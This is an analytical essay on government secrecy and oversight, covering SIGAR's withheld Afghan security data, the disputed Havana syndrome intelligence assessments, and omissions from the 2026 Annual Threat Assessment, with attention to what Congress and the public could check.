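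The forces' target strength remained unclassified on its own but became secret when printed beside their actual strength, so SIGAR couldn't report how close the forces were to their target.

The Lead Inspector General, who issued a separate series of public reports on the American military operation, also could no longer publish figures on Afghan attrition, casualties, readiness or strength.

### The dispute over district control

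Since January 2016, SIGAR had also published estimates of who controlled Afghanistan's 407 districts. Resolute Support's commanders rated each district on a five-point scale, from insurgent control to government control. They used their own judgment to weigh governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications.

In January 2018 the Pentagon told SIGAR not to publish the latest ratings, even though they were marked unclassified. Sopko wrote in SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2018) that SIGAR had never received such an instruction. He added that the loss of the data was more worrying because the government's share of districts had been falling. SIGAR instead used older figures on control of the population, which the Pentagon itself had published the previous month.

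The Pentagon quickly backed down. A spokesman blamed "a human error in labeling", according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Says Human Error Muzzled Afghanistan Watchdog's Report*. Doubleday (2018) reported in *SIGAR hasn't received formal clearance to release Taliban district-control data* that Sopko was glad officials "came to their senses" but still lacked formal permission to publish the data. Permission came on February 15, along with a declassified map and ratings for every district.

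This may have been a labelling mistake, but if so, it got through more than one stage. SIGAR had received an explicit instruction not to publish, and had printed that instruction in a report that the military normally checked in draft.

The restored data, in an addendum by SIGAR (2018), showed 56 percent of districts under government control or influence, 14 percent under insurgent control or influence, and 30 percent contested. The insurgents' share had doubled since 2015. Readers could also check a statement by General John Nicholson, Campbell's successor, who had told reporters in November that population control was "roughly the same" as in 2016. That was true of the government's share, but the share of Afghans living in insurgent areas had risen from about 8 to 12 percent.

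### The end of the district assessments

In early 2019 Resolute Support stopped assessing districts. The last assessment was dated October 22, 2018. Resolute Support told SIGAR that the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander, and it had no other product that gave the command this information. The Afghan Studies Center (2019) reported that the military also cited "uncertainty in the models" behind the data. USAID OIG (2019) reported that the military stopped using a tracker of reforms in the Afghan forces in the same quarter.

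The ratings were subjective, so the complaint about uncertainty had some basis. But Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* reports that in 2017 the command told SIGAR it was improving the method by relying more on regional commanders' informed opinions. Senior officers had also cited the data as an important measure of success. The method's weaknesses were a reason to publish the data with caveats, as SIGAR had been doing.

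Publication also let outsiders compare the military's ratings with their own. In mid-2018 the military counted 226 districts under government control or influence. *Afghanistan watchdog*, from the Long War Journal of FDD, a Washington think tank that kept its own count, put only 145 under government control. The two counts may have used different definitions, but they agreed closely on the Taliban's share, at 49 and 52 districts respectively. They differed mostly over which districts were contested.

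Congress and the public used the ratings to judge whether the war was going well, though the commander may well have had better information for planning operations. Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019) reproduces SIGAR's view that the ratings were the command's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked changes in security. When the assessments ended, cleared readers lost the information too, because there was nothing to put in the annex.

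### Whether secrecy was justified

Campbell's argument that the data could help the Taliban is strongest for recent, detailed information about particular units and weak for national totals. The casualty figures withheld in 2017 were one or two months old when SIGAR received them, and the strength figures were three months old. The Taliban also presumably knew which districts they held.

The military did not apply the argument consistently. In 2017 it classified the readiness of army and police equipment but said the same standard did not apply to aircraft. The Taliban would not obviously gain more from knowing how many trucks worked than how many aircraft did. Publishing unfavorable figures could still have hurt Afghan morale or helped Taliban propaganda, but that is a different argument from saying the figures exposed troops to attack.

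The claim that the Afghan government asked for secrecy is true of only part of the data. SIGAR's table attributes only one of the 33 restrictions, the one on casualties, to an Afghan decision. The military said it had to restrict such data for as long as Kabul did, according to The Sun (Nigeria)'s *U.S classifies data on casualties, attrition in Afghan forces* (2017). The other 32 restrictions were based on a "new interpretation" of Resolute Support's classification guide. The Pentagon had to respect NATO's markings, but this was a weak outside constraint because Nicholson commanded both the NATO mission and the American forces.

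In an October 2021 radio interview, Sopko described a broader Afghan request. He said that President Ashraf Ghani's government had asked the United States not to share casualty rates, measures of efficiency, or information about corruption and the army's ability to stand alone (Connecticut Public, 2021). Afghan officials may have made requests that the table doesn't record, or Sopko may have been simplifying. In either case, the table is better evidence of the official reasons, because SIGAR compiled it at the time from what the military had told it.

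At the 2017 hearing, Sopko said the new test seemed to let the Afghans "classify anything that is embarrassing". He argued that under that test he couldn't have told the public about nearly $500 million spent on transport planes that couldn't operate in Afghanistan, or about patrol boats bought for a landlocked country. Neither purchase was among the 33 restricted measures, so he was warning about where the practice could lead. His concern was reasonable, because a foreign government's request could become a way around the American ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment.

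### What a broken series costs

Readers learn very little from one quarter's attrition rate unless they can compare it with earlier quarters to see whether the forces are losing people faster. When officials move the latest figure to an annex, they therefore also make the older public figures less useful. The halt to public evaluations of AI models raises the same problem.

Releasing later figures doesn't fully make up for a gap in the public record. By April 2018 the exact strength of the Afghan forces was public again, at 296,409 people, according to Small Wars Journal (2018). But the public still lacked current figures for attrition and casualties, which would have helped explain why the forces had shrunk. If a command also changes its method during a gap, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the figures before and after it is real.

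Congress, the Pentagon and the State Department could request the annex, but many congressional staff could not read it. Legislators who relied on those staff to follow the war had to find time to study the annex themselves or go without the data.

SIGAR couldn't prevent any of this, but it marked each omission clearly, unlike the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference, which gave readers no sign that it had a secret annex on the Steele dossier. SIGAR's readers knew which questions had secret answers, and its 2017 table showed who had restricted each figure and why. This gave journalists and legislators something specific to ask about. The quick reversals in 2015 and 2018 suggest that such questions helped, although the military kept most of the October 2017 restrictions in place the following quarter.

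### The collapse of the Afghan forces in 2021

The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021 as the United States withdrew. The next month, leaders of the House oversight committee asked SIGAR to examine the causes. In an interim evaluation in May 2022, SIGAR named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the single most important factor.

Sopko thought the withheld data would have revealed how weak the forces were. Sopko (2021) again called for its release in *Unanswered Questions and Why We Need To Know The Answers*, a speech to military journalists. Dawn's *State Department, Pentagon are concealing Afghanistan data, says US watchdog* quotes him as saying that most of the data was all anyone needed to tell whether the forces were "a real fighting force or a house of cards". KVIA reported that he also said it would have helped Congress and the public judge "whether we should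 have ended our efforts".

Officials were still asking for secrecy after the Afghan government it was meant to protect had fallen. According to Dawn, the State Department had recently asked SIGAR to redact about 2,400 items on its website, including Ghani's name. SIGAR found that only four needed redaction.

Sopko's claim about the data is probably too strong. Casualties, attrition and equipment readiness affect whether an army can last, but these figures described forces that still had American help, so they could not have shown how quickly units would stop fighting without it. Some of the numbers were also unreliable. In audits released in early 2015, SIGAR (2015) found no assurance that the personnel and payroll data for the army or police were accurate, and Sopko later told Congress that the rolls included thousands of "ghost" soldiers and police.

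Officials and legislators who could read the annex had access to the withheld data for years, and the United States kept funding the Afghan forces. Publication might have brought more public pressure to change course, but no one can know whether that would have affected the outcome.

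## The assessments of Havana syndrome, 2023 to 2026

SIGAR's readers knew which Afghan figures were secret and who had restricted them. People following the dispute over Havana syndrome have had much less information, and both sides have relied on evidence the public couldn't see. Intelligence agencies said in 2023 and 2025 that a foreign attack was very unlikely. A senior congressman with access to secret material said the agencies were hiding the truth, and in June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) withdrew both assessments.

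### The incidents and the expert panel

In late 2016, staff at the American embassy in Havana began reporting dizziness, ringing in the ears, headaches and trouble thinking, often after a loud, unexplained sound or a feeling of pressure from one direction. The government calls these events "anomalous health incidents". More than 1,400 people with ties to the US government have since reported one, according to a congressional count cited in *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026).

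The first doctors to examine the patients from Cuba thought the symptoms resembled traumatic brain injury, and the CIA adopted the working theory that a foreign government was attacking its staff. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Review of CIA's Efforts to Provide Facilitated Medical Care and Benefits* (2025) describes how support for that theory declined inside the agency after 2021. It also notes broad agreement that the incidents don't all have the same cause.

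The government also asked a panel of scientists, doctors and engineers what could produce the symptoms. The panel had access to more than 1,000 classified documents and spoke to patients. In February 2022 the DNI, Avril Haines, and the CIA's director, William Burns, released a declassified executive summary (ODNI, *Press Releases 2022*, 2022). *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*, a House report (Crawford, 2024), includes the panel's six findings. The panel thought that known medical or environmental conditions could not easily explain some of the incidents, and that psychological and social factors alone could not account for their core features. It considered pulsed radio-frequency energy a plausible cause, along with ultrasound at close range.

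The panel had studied what could cause such symptoms. The agencies separately assessed whether a foreign government had caused them.

### The judgments of March 2023

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) gives the agencies' answer. In ODNI's *DNI Statement on the Intelligence Community Assessment on AHIs* (2023), Haines described the release as "key judgments and investigative efforts" from the assessment. The public text is only two pages long, but it breaks the main judgment into three lines of inquiry and states the agencies' confidence in each.

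| Question | Majority view | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Was a foreign adversary responsible? | "Very unlikely": two agencies with moderate-to-high confidence, three with moderate | "Unlikely": two agencies, low confidence |
| Does intelligence point to an adversary? | Very unlikely that one played a role: two moderate-to-high, three moderate | One "unlikely", low confidence; one abstained |
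| Did a deliberate mechanism, such as a weapon, cause the symptoms? | Very unlikely: two high, three moderate | Two "unlikely", low confidence |
| Does the medical evidence point to an adversary? | It points away: five moderate | One low confidence; one abstained |

The agencies had investigated hundreds of incidents, looking for suspicious people nearby and for patterns among the victims. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of adversary activity. They found no credible evidence that an adversary had a weapon or listening device that was causing the incidents. They thought existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors had probably caused the symptoms, but claimed only that these could plausibly explain "many" of the cases.

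Unlike the 2002 Iraq white paper, the public text also gives reasons for the agencies' doubts. One agency considered the evidence less compelling because American intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities. Two thought radio-frequency energy was a plausible cause, partly because of the expert panel's work. Another had low confidence in the medical judgment because the main study was still unpublished.

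But the agencies are anonymous. Readers of the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference could see that the National Security Agency had less confidence than the others. On Iraq, the doubts about the aluminium tubes mattered because they came from the government's nuclear experts. Here, readers can't tell whether the two doubting agencies know more or less about radio-frequency weapons than the other five.

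### The January 2025 update

The agencies revisited the question in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), which they published ten days before President Biden left office. Five agencies still judged foreign responsibility "very unlikely", with the same levels of confidence as before. The other two shifted because of new reporting that foreign research on directed-energy weapons was making progress:

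- One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm "a small, undetermined subset" of the people who reported symptoms.
- The other saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but still thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a reported incident.

Both agencies had low confidence, and an official quoted by the Miami Herald said neither could point to a specific case. All the agencies agreed that no compelling intelligence tied a foreign actor to any particular incident, but that they couldn't rule out foreign involvement in a small number of cases.

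An intelligence official told reporters that the change was "subtle", a move from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" with confidence still low, according to the broadcaster VOA. A White House spokesman drew attention to the "shift in key judgments". Under the agencies' standard terms, such a move could be anything from almost nothing to 35 percentage points. The question had also changed, from the reported incidents in general in the 2023 judgment to a small subset of victims in the first agency's new one. An agency could consistently think that an adversary probably wasn't behind the incidents as a whole but may well have attacked a few people.

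The five agencies emphasised "sensitive intelligence reporting" that pointed away from foreign involvement. According to NBC News' *Split emerges among U.S. spy agencies over mysterious 'Havana syndrome'*, an official said this included information that adversaries were surprised by the incidents, or had made clear in internal communications that they were not responsible. If the reporting is sound, it is probably the strongest evidence against an attack. But the agencies can't publish such evidence, because doing so would reveal whose communications they were reading. They conceded that they might have failed to detect a covert operation. Officials who knew nothing of such an operation would also have been surprised by the incidents.

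### The dispute over the medical studies

Outsiders can check some of the medical evidence, because researchers published much of it. Doctors at the University of Miami and the University of Pennsylvania found signs suggesting brain injury in people who had reported incidents, but other scientists criticised their methods. Scientific American's *A 'Havana Syndrome' Investigation in Congress Rests on Politics, Not Science* argues that an influential 2018 study of patients from Cuba found only minor brain changes, consistent with prolonged stress. It says the researchers themselves warned that individual variation might explain the changes.

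Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then ran a study with a control group. In 2024, they reported no significant evidence of brain injury on scans and no difference from the controls on most clinical measures. The 2023 assessment had relied on preliminary data from this study, and the agencies cited the published results in 2025.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, 28 percent of the NIH patients had functional neurological disorders, in the form of persistent dizziness, compared with only one of the controls. The lead researcher told the committee's staff that the cause was unknown and that the dizziness "could be consistent with" a directed energy cause. A quarter of the patients also had cataracts and none of the controls reported any, but this difference means much less because the researchers didn't send the controls to an eye specialist.

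The main weakness of the NIH evidence is that it compares groups. If most of the patients had ordinary illnesses and a few had been attacked, the average patient might look much like the average control. The study is therefore evidence against a common injury, but it is little evidence against attacks on the small subset that the two agencies had in mind in 2025. According to Scribner (2026) in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*, researchers also did not see some patients until more than 1,400 days after their symptoms began.

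The NIH suspended the study in August 2024, partly because participants complained that the CIA had coerced them into joining.

The agencies' conclusions also affected staff seeking compensation. The CIA declined to support the factual part of their workers' compensation claims, in line with its view that an attack was very unlikely. By the end of 2023, 21 percent of CIA applicants had won approval, compared with 67 percent of those from other agencies, though more succeeded later. The Senate committee also found that the CIA had started scaling back its programmes for affected staff more than a year before the 2023 assessment. This fits the critics' suspicion that the agency had reached its conclusion early, although an interim assessment in January 2022 had already leaned towards the same conclusion.

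### The House subcommittee's interim report

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee's CIA subcommittee, published an interim report on December 5, 2024, five weeks before the agencies' update. His staff had conducted 48 interviews, 11 of them transcribed, and reviewed more than 5,000 pages from the intelligence agencies, 2,500 from a Defense Department office and 3,400 from whistleblowers.

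Crawford found that the 2023 assessment "lacked analytic integrity", and that its problems "may include a rush to convey a consensus" to control what the public, policymakers and the agencies' own employees believed. The two published pages showed that two agencies had dissented from the main judgment and that confidence varied, though officials may well have talked as though there were a consensus. The subcommittee criticized how the agencies had reached their judgments, but did not accuse them of publishing judgments that differed from the secret ones.

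Crawford was "convinced" that a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents, but admitted that he could not fully explain why in an unclassified report. He promised a classified report explaining why he found the agencies' conclusions "dubious at best, and misleading at worst". The public report's footnote to his statement about a foreign adversary cites a CBS News story.

Some of the reasoning he did publish is weak. He argued that because the agencies had delayed and redacted documents, there "must be something" that their leaders wanted to hide from Congress. But agencies often resist requests for secret files, even when the files contain nothing embarrassing. He also argued that because intelligence staff are psychologically screened, the incidents had to be more than medical, environmental or social. Screening may make staff less likely to invent symptoms, but it doesn't stop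 them from getting ill.

Crawford considered the expert panel's findings more accurate than the assessment. The two conflict less than he suggested, since a weapon could be physically plausible even if no one had used one. They do disagree about the hardest cases, which the panel thought were hard to explain by ordinary causes.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had also received secret briefings. He said that the report had "uncovered no new evidence" of foreign involvement or improper analysis, and complained that Republicans had published it without showing it to Democrats. A spokesperson for the DNI's office and an anonymous CIA official denied that their agencies were withholding relevant information. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for more than two dozen victims, agreed with Crawford and said that he "had authorized access to classified information". VOA's *Renewed concerns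 that US adversary behind 'Havana Syndrome'* reports all of these statements.

### The recall of June 2026

Crawford became chairman of the full committee in 2025 and gave large amounts of classified material to the new DNI, Tulsi Gabbard. In January 2026 the committee asked her office to withdraw the assessments. Reports had just emerged that the Biden administration had secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts.

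On June 11 one of Gabbard's deputies signed a memorandum recalling both assessments, according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) gave the fullest account of the grounds. Analysts had allegedly:

- left out intelligence that didn't support their conclusions, and failed to use all the available sources;
- mischaracterised their sources, and omitted facts that readers needed to judge them;
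- suppressed alternative analyses;
- relied on "an ethically flawed medical study" without mentioning criticism of it;
- limited the collection of new intelligence, to protect a conclusion that rested on "the absence of evidence".

An outsider can check the complaint about the medical study. The public version of the January 2025 assessment cites the NIH research as support, but doesn't mention that the NIH had suspended the study five months earlier or that participants had complained of coercion. That was a serious omission. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also said that his agency had never designed the study to find out whether a foreign adversary was responsible, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. The 2023 analysts had, however, described the NIH data as preliminary.

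The claim about suppressed alternatives is harder to accept as it stands, because both public texts include minority views and the second mentions four ways the analysts might be wrong. The classified record could still contain other analyses that both texts left out. Outsiders cannot test the most important charge, that analysts excluded contrary intelligence.

The timing of the recall raised questions about motive. Gabbard had announced her resignation in May, and CNN's Lillis, in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, expected the recall to be one of her last acts and wrote that it was unclear whether a new inquiry would follow. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) lists retracting finished intelligence among the tools the administration has used through the DNI's office. It also describes how Gabbard removed the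 acting head of the National Intelligence Council in 2025, after he refused to rethink an assessment, about a Venezuelan gang, that had undercut the administration's case in court.

That record is a good reason to be suspicious of any recall, but the political benefit of this one is less obvious. Lillis notes that the issue has long cut across party lines, and an affected former CIA officer writing in War on the Rocks blames the agency's leaders under both the first Trump administration and Biden. Gabbard had also promised a review of the assessments. (Crawford had made a similar complaint about the other side in January 2025, accusing the Biden administration of forcing out the update at its "bitter end", in the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025).)

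A replacement assessment may take a long time. The National Intelligence Council drafted both assessments, and Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, soon dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff.

### The second House report and its classified counterpart

The full House Intelligence Committee approved a second interim report, *Investigation into the Intelligence Community's Mishandling of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2026), on November 17, 2026, and Crawford released it on December 8. The 84-page report draws on 74 interviews and about 45,000 pages of documents. It covers only a "limited topic area", the medical response, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Crawford & House Intelligence Committee Release Unclassified Investigative Report* (Byers, 2026). A larger classified report is available to committee members and to executive branch officials with the right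 clearance.

The investigators accused CIA officials and some NIH researchers of interfering in medical research and then trying to cover this up. They gave examples that journalists can follow up:

- Officials objected when Michael Hoffer, a specialist at the University of Miami, diagnosed brain injuries, and pressed him to use the word "concussion".
- An NIH researcher asked the Pennsylvania team in 2018 to delay publishing its brain scans, partly because of "geopolitical ramifications".
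- A CIA officer testified that officials had repeatedly told him to join the NIH study before he could get treatment at Walter Reed, a military hospital.

The committee also referred two criminal cases to the Justice Department. According to Raw Story's *Havana syndrome victims say new report proves the CIA betrayed them* (2026), the CIA's spokesperson replied that the agency had given the committee "extraordinary access". Himes disputed some of the findings but acknowledged that officers had been mistreated. Bhattacharya opened an investigation into the NIH's involvement and said he would bar its staff from classified research in their official roles.

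These allegations are much more specific than those in the 2024 report, and Himes's partial agreement makes the ones about mistreatment more credible. But the committee did not determine what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was responsible. Even if officials bullied patients and pressured doctors, they could still have been right that there was no attack.

The first of the five main findings in the public part accuses an organisation, whose name is redacted, of "direct and surreptitious involvement" in diagnoses and research. The committee also claims a "decade-long pattern of analytic misconduct" across the intelligence agencies. Byers says the classified report contains similar findings on other topics, which the public can't examine.

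### When both sides appeal to secret evidence

Two groups who have seen secret evidence disagree about what it shows, so a voter can't settle the matter by asking one of them. Crawford and Himes both had access to classified information in December 2024 and contradicted each other. Without the documents, most people will probably believe whichever of the two belongs to their own party.

The House committee had supplied Gabbard's team with documents and findings, and it credits that material with bringing about the DNI's recall. The recall therefore isn't fully independent confirmation of the committee's allegations, although Crawford welcomed it as independent. The five agencies that found an attack "very unlikely" weren't fully independent of each other either, since they shared much of the same reporting.

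Burns's change of mind is some evidence in the agencies' favor. He took over the CIA expecting to find that Russia was responsible, and warned his Russian counterparts in late 2021, but gradually came to accept his analysts' view. This makes it harder to believe that the agency's leadership had wanted a harmless explanation from the start. But Greg Edgreen, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency's inquiry and had also seen secret material, told the House that he suspected Russia and that there was consistently "a Russia nexus", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

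The agencies have a harder case to prove than their critics, because no single document could show that an attack never happened. The critics could make a strong case by releasing one good report that ties a foreign government to one incident. Gabbard had the power to declassify intelligence and had used it freely on the 2017 election assessment, but she apparently recalled the Havana assessments without publishing any such report. Although publishing one might have exposed a source, the lack of one still counts somewhat against the belief, common among victims, that the government holds clear proof of Russian guilt.

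Officials could make the dispute easier to judge without revealing the intelligence. They could name the two agencies that changed their judgments in 2025, or say how many relevant reports the analysts had left out and whether any concerned a specific incident. This information would be most credible if it came from a reviewer who had no part in the original assessments or the campaign to withdraw them. The Senate committee's nonpartisan audit staff came closest to that role, but they were reviewing medical care and benefits and took no position on whether there had been an attack.

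## The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment and what Congress was told

In March 2026, the intelligence agencies' yearly report on threats to the United States left out foreign interference in American elections. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had stopped briefing Congress on the subject the year before, according to the Reuters investigation *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). These omissions seemed to weaken officials' frequent defence of thin public reports, that members of Congress can see the rest.

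### The yearly report and its two hearings

The agencies published yearly threat assessments long before Congress made them compulsory in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code, the DNI must submit the report by the first Monday in February. It must be unclassified, except for any annex needed to protect sources and methods. The DNI must also testify about it in an open hearing if the committees that receive it ask. A closed hearing can follow immediately to cover anything officials must withhold to protect sources and methods.

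This pairing worked well for one question at the Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, because the public learned that an answer existed and who would hear it. Senator Jack Reed asked whether other countries were giving Iran intelligence to help it target American forces. CIA Director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran was asking Russia and China for such help but wouldn't say in public whether it was getting any. He said he knew the answer and would give it in a classified session, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026).

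The statute has two obvious weaknesses. It sets no penalty for lateness, and the 2026 report came out about six weeks after the deadline. It also doesn't list any subjects the report must cover.

### What disappeared in 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) was organised mainly by adversary. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) starts with threats to the American homeland, such as drugs, migration and terrorism, following the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy. Several subjects from earlier years are missing or nearly so:

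- **Foreign threats to US elections.** Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said this was the first assessment since 2017 to leave them out. The report lists "disinformation and influence operations" among Russia's tools but doesn't connect them with American voting.
- **Climate change.** It had already vanished in 2025, for the first time in over a decade, according to Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*. The 2026 edition has one sentence on extreme weather as a cause of migration. It also describes Arctic waters as becoming more accessible to shipping, without explaining why.
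- **AI in election interference and disinformation.** Officials had discussed this at length at the 2024 hearing, Defense One (2026) noted.
- **Whether Iran was building a bomb.** The 2025 edition, quoted by Tollast (2025), in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, was explicit: "We continue to assess Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". The 2026 edition doesn't address the question directly.

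Other passages are vague. The National Interest (2026) praised the report's analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. For example, the report refers to Chinese "pre-positioning" for cyberattacks without naming Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that American officials had already publicly blamed on China. The report uses terms such as "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout, but it gives no confidence levels and records no dissents, whereas the published judgments on Iran in 2007 and on Havana syndrome in 2023 did both.

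When the 2025 assessment omitted climate, Gabbard said she hadn't told the agencies to avoid the subject and that the report focused on the "most extreme and critical direct threats", according to The Independent. That explanation seems inconsistent with the 2026 edition, which covers the strain that retirees will put on German and Italian pensions. Sikorsky also points out that the 2019 assessment, from Trump's first term, warned that climate hazards were intensifying. Last year Gabbard gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate, accusing it of pursuing a "political agenda" at odds with the President's priorities.

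She didn't explain why the election section was missing. Warner asked whether she was saying that there was no foreign threat to the 2026 midterms. She didn't answer yes or no, but said that the agencies remained focused on "any collection and intelligence that show a potential foreign threat".

Reuters reporters interpreted it as a no. *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections* (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay, 2026) reported that she "denied the existence" of a threat. In another version of the story, Landay wrote more accurately that she "did not cite any foreign threat", but it also opened by reporting that the agencies had identified none.

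### The testimony on Iran's nuclear programme

The other dispute at the hearing was about what Gabbard did say. American bombers had struck Iran's uranium enrichment sites in June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the White House cited an imminent nuclear threat as a reason. The table compares that claim with what intelligence officials said. *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, a transcript from Senator Jon Ossoff's office, includes his exchange with Gabbard and the White House statement.

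| Source | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| White House | March 1 | "the imminent nuclear threat posed by the Iranian regime" |
| Gabbard's written statement | Submitted March 17 | The enrichment programme "was obliterated"; "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability" |
| Published assessment | March 18 | Before the war, Iran "was intending to try to recover from the devastation of its nuclear infrastructure" |
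| Gabbard's spoken remarks | March 18 | Before the war, Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" |
| Gabbard's answer to Ossoff | March 18 | Iran "maintained the intention to rebuild" its enrichment capabilities |

The assessment and the written statement, Gabbard (2026), are consistent and describe Iran as wanting to rebuild but not having begun to restore its ability to enrich uranium. The spoken version, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), describes Iran as already acting on that intention and omits the sentence about "no efforts". Both versions could be literally true if Iran had been repairing other nuclear sites but not its enrichment plants. Gabbard didn't say that, though, and when Ossoff read the written lines back to her, she confirmed that they were the agencies' assessment.

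Warner asked why the two versions differed. She said she had skipped some portions because "time was running long", and he accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president". The transcripts only partly support her explanation. She did cut other passages, but the one on enrichment was about 70 words long, and she replaced it with a sentence of about 45. She also added remarks on Sudan, Ethiopia and Somalia that weren't in the written text.

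The written passage was awkward for the White House because it supported one of Trump's claims and undercut another. If the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and Iran hadn't tried to rebuild it, it was harder to argue that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat eight months later. But Ratcliffe told senators that Iran still had the same amount of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, so the administration could argue that Iran posed some danger even without working enrichment plants.

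Gabbard instead told Ossoff that only the President could determine whether a threat was imminent, and she stood by this at a House hearing the next day, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*. Intelligence agencies don't decide when to go to war, but they routinely estimate how soon an adversary could do something dangerous, as they did for an Iranian bomb in 2007. The 2026 assessment itself estimates when Iran could have had a missile capable of reaching the United States. Ratcliffe did tell the Senate that Iran had posed an "immediate threat".

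The discrepancy became public within hours, whereas the full contrast between the Iraq white paper and the classified estimate took about nine months to emerge. Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026) reported that Gabbard had submitted her written statement the night before. Her office published it the same day in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and later posted the spoken version. Because all these texts were unclassified, outsiders still can't tell which comes closest to the classified intelligence.

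### What reached Congress

Banco and Landay published their findings on November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections. They relied on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, but each claim had fewer than eight sources.

| Claim | Sources | Official reply |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and staff briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 | Two people familiar with the matter | None quoted |
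| Gabbard's office stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025 | Two people familiar with the matter and a former US official | Officials said her successor had resumed the briefings |
| The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council | Two US officials | The CIA "participates fully" in providing assessments through the council |
| None of the council's assessments focused on the war in Iran | Five current and former officials | An ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines" |

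The sources are anonymous, and some may have held grudges against Gabbard, who had resigned in June. But Warner had already made a similar complaint on the record about the election briefings. At the March hearing, he said the committee had been asking for months for briefings that were "required by law" (Quesada, 2026, *DNI Director Tulsi Gabbard Testifies on Intelligence Briefings*). The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard and Patel deny knowledge of Trump emergency election order plans* reports that he also accused Gabbard of failing to provide legally required reports on election interference.

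The CIA's reply is a weak denial, because an agency could take part in the council's work without writing any of it. Reuters found that the CIA had continued to share intelligence with the council and work with it on some reports.

The pauses after the operations in Iran and Venezuela were short, but they came when Congress most needed to know what the agencies thought. Gabbard's team had accused legislators of leaking to the press. Fear of leaks can justify limiting who receives a particularly sensitive report, but it is a poor reason to stop sending reports altogether.

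According to two former officials and a current one, some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. If so, some judgments are never written down, so legislators can't compare them with the public report even if they have full access to the classified text, and the committees can't use their power to disclose them.

Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August, restored the election briefings before the midterms. This was an improvement, but it also shows how much Congress's access had depended on who was DNI.

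### Why silence is harder to check than a false statement

Critics can challenge a misstatement more easily than an omission. Senators could compare Gabbard's written and spoken statements about Iran and ask her to explain the difference. But when a report omits a subject, readers can't tell whether officials moved it to a classified annex, thought it too minor to include, or dropped it for political reasons.

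The annex is probably the least likely explanation for the missing election section. The statute allows an annex only for sources and methods related to matters in the report, so on a plain reading officials shouldn't move a whole subject out of the public text and into the annex. The foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", but it doesn't mention an annex, and the 2025 edition made almost the same offer.

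A political motive for the omission seems more likely to me than a belief that the threat had faded or a wish to save space, though the evidence is circumstantial and no document ordering it has emerged. The agencies had found for years that Russia, China and Iran were trying to sway American voters. If those countries had stopped, that would have been important news and safe to publish. The suspension of briefings to Congress also makes it harder to believe that officials were just saving space.

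### What a required list of topics would fix

Congress could amend the statute to require every assessment to cover specific subjects, such as foreign interference in elections, cyberattacks and nuclear proliferation. For each subject, the agencies would have to give a judgment, say they had nothing significant to report, or say the details were in the annex. Leaving out elections would then clearly break the law, and readers would know which of the innocent explanations officials were relying on.

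A list would do less to improve the quality of what the agencies write. They could meet a requirement to cover climate change with a sentence as thin as the 2026 one on extreme weather. Any list would also reflect the concerns of the Congress that wrote it and could miss new dangers. It would not have prevented the dispute over Iran, because the report covered Iran's nuclear programme.

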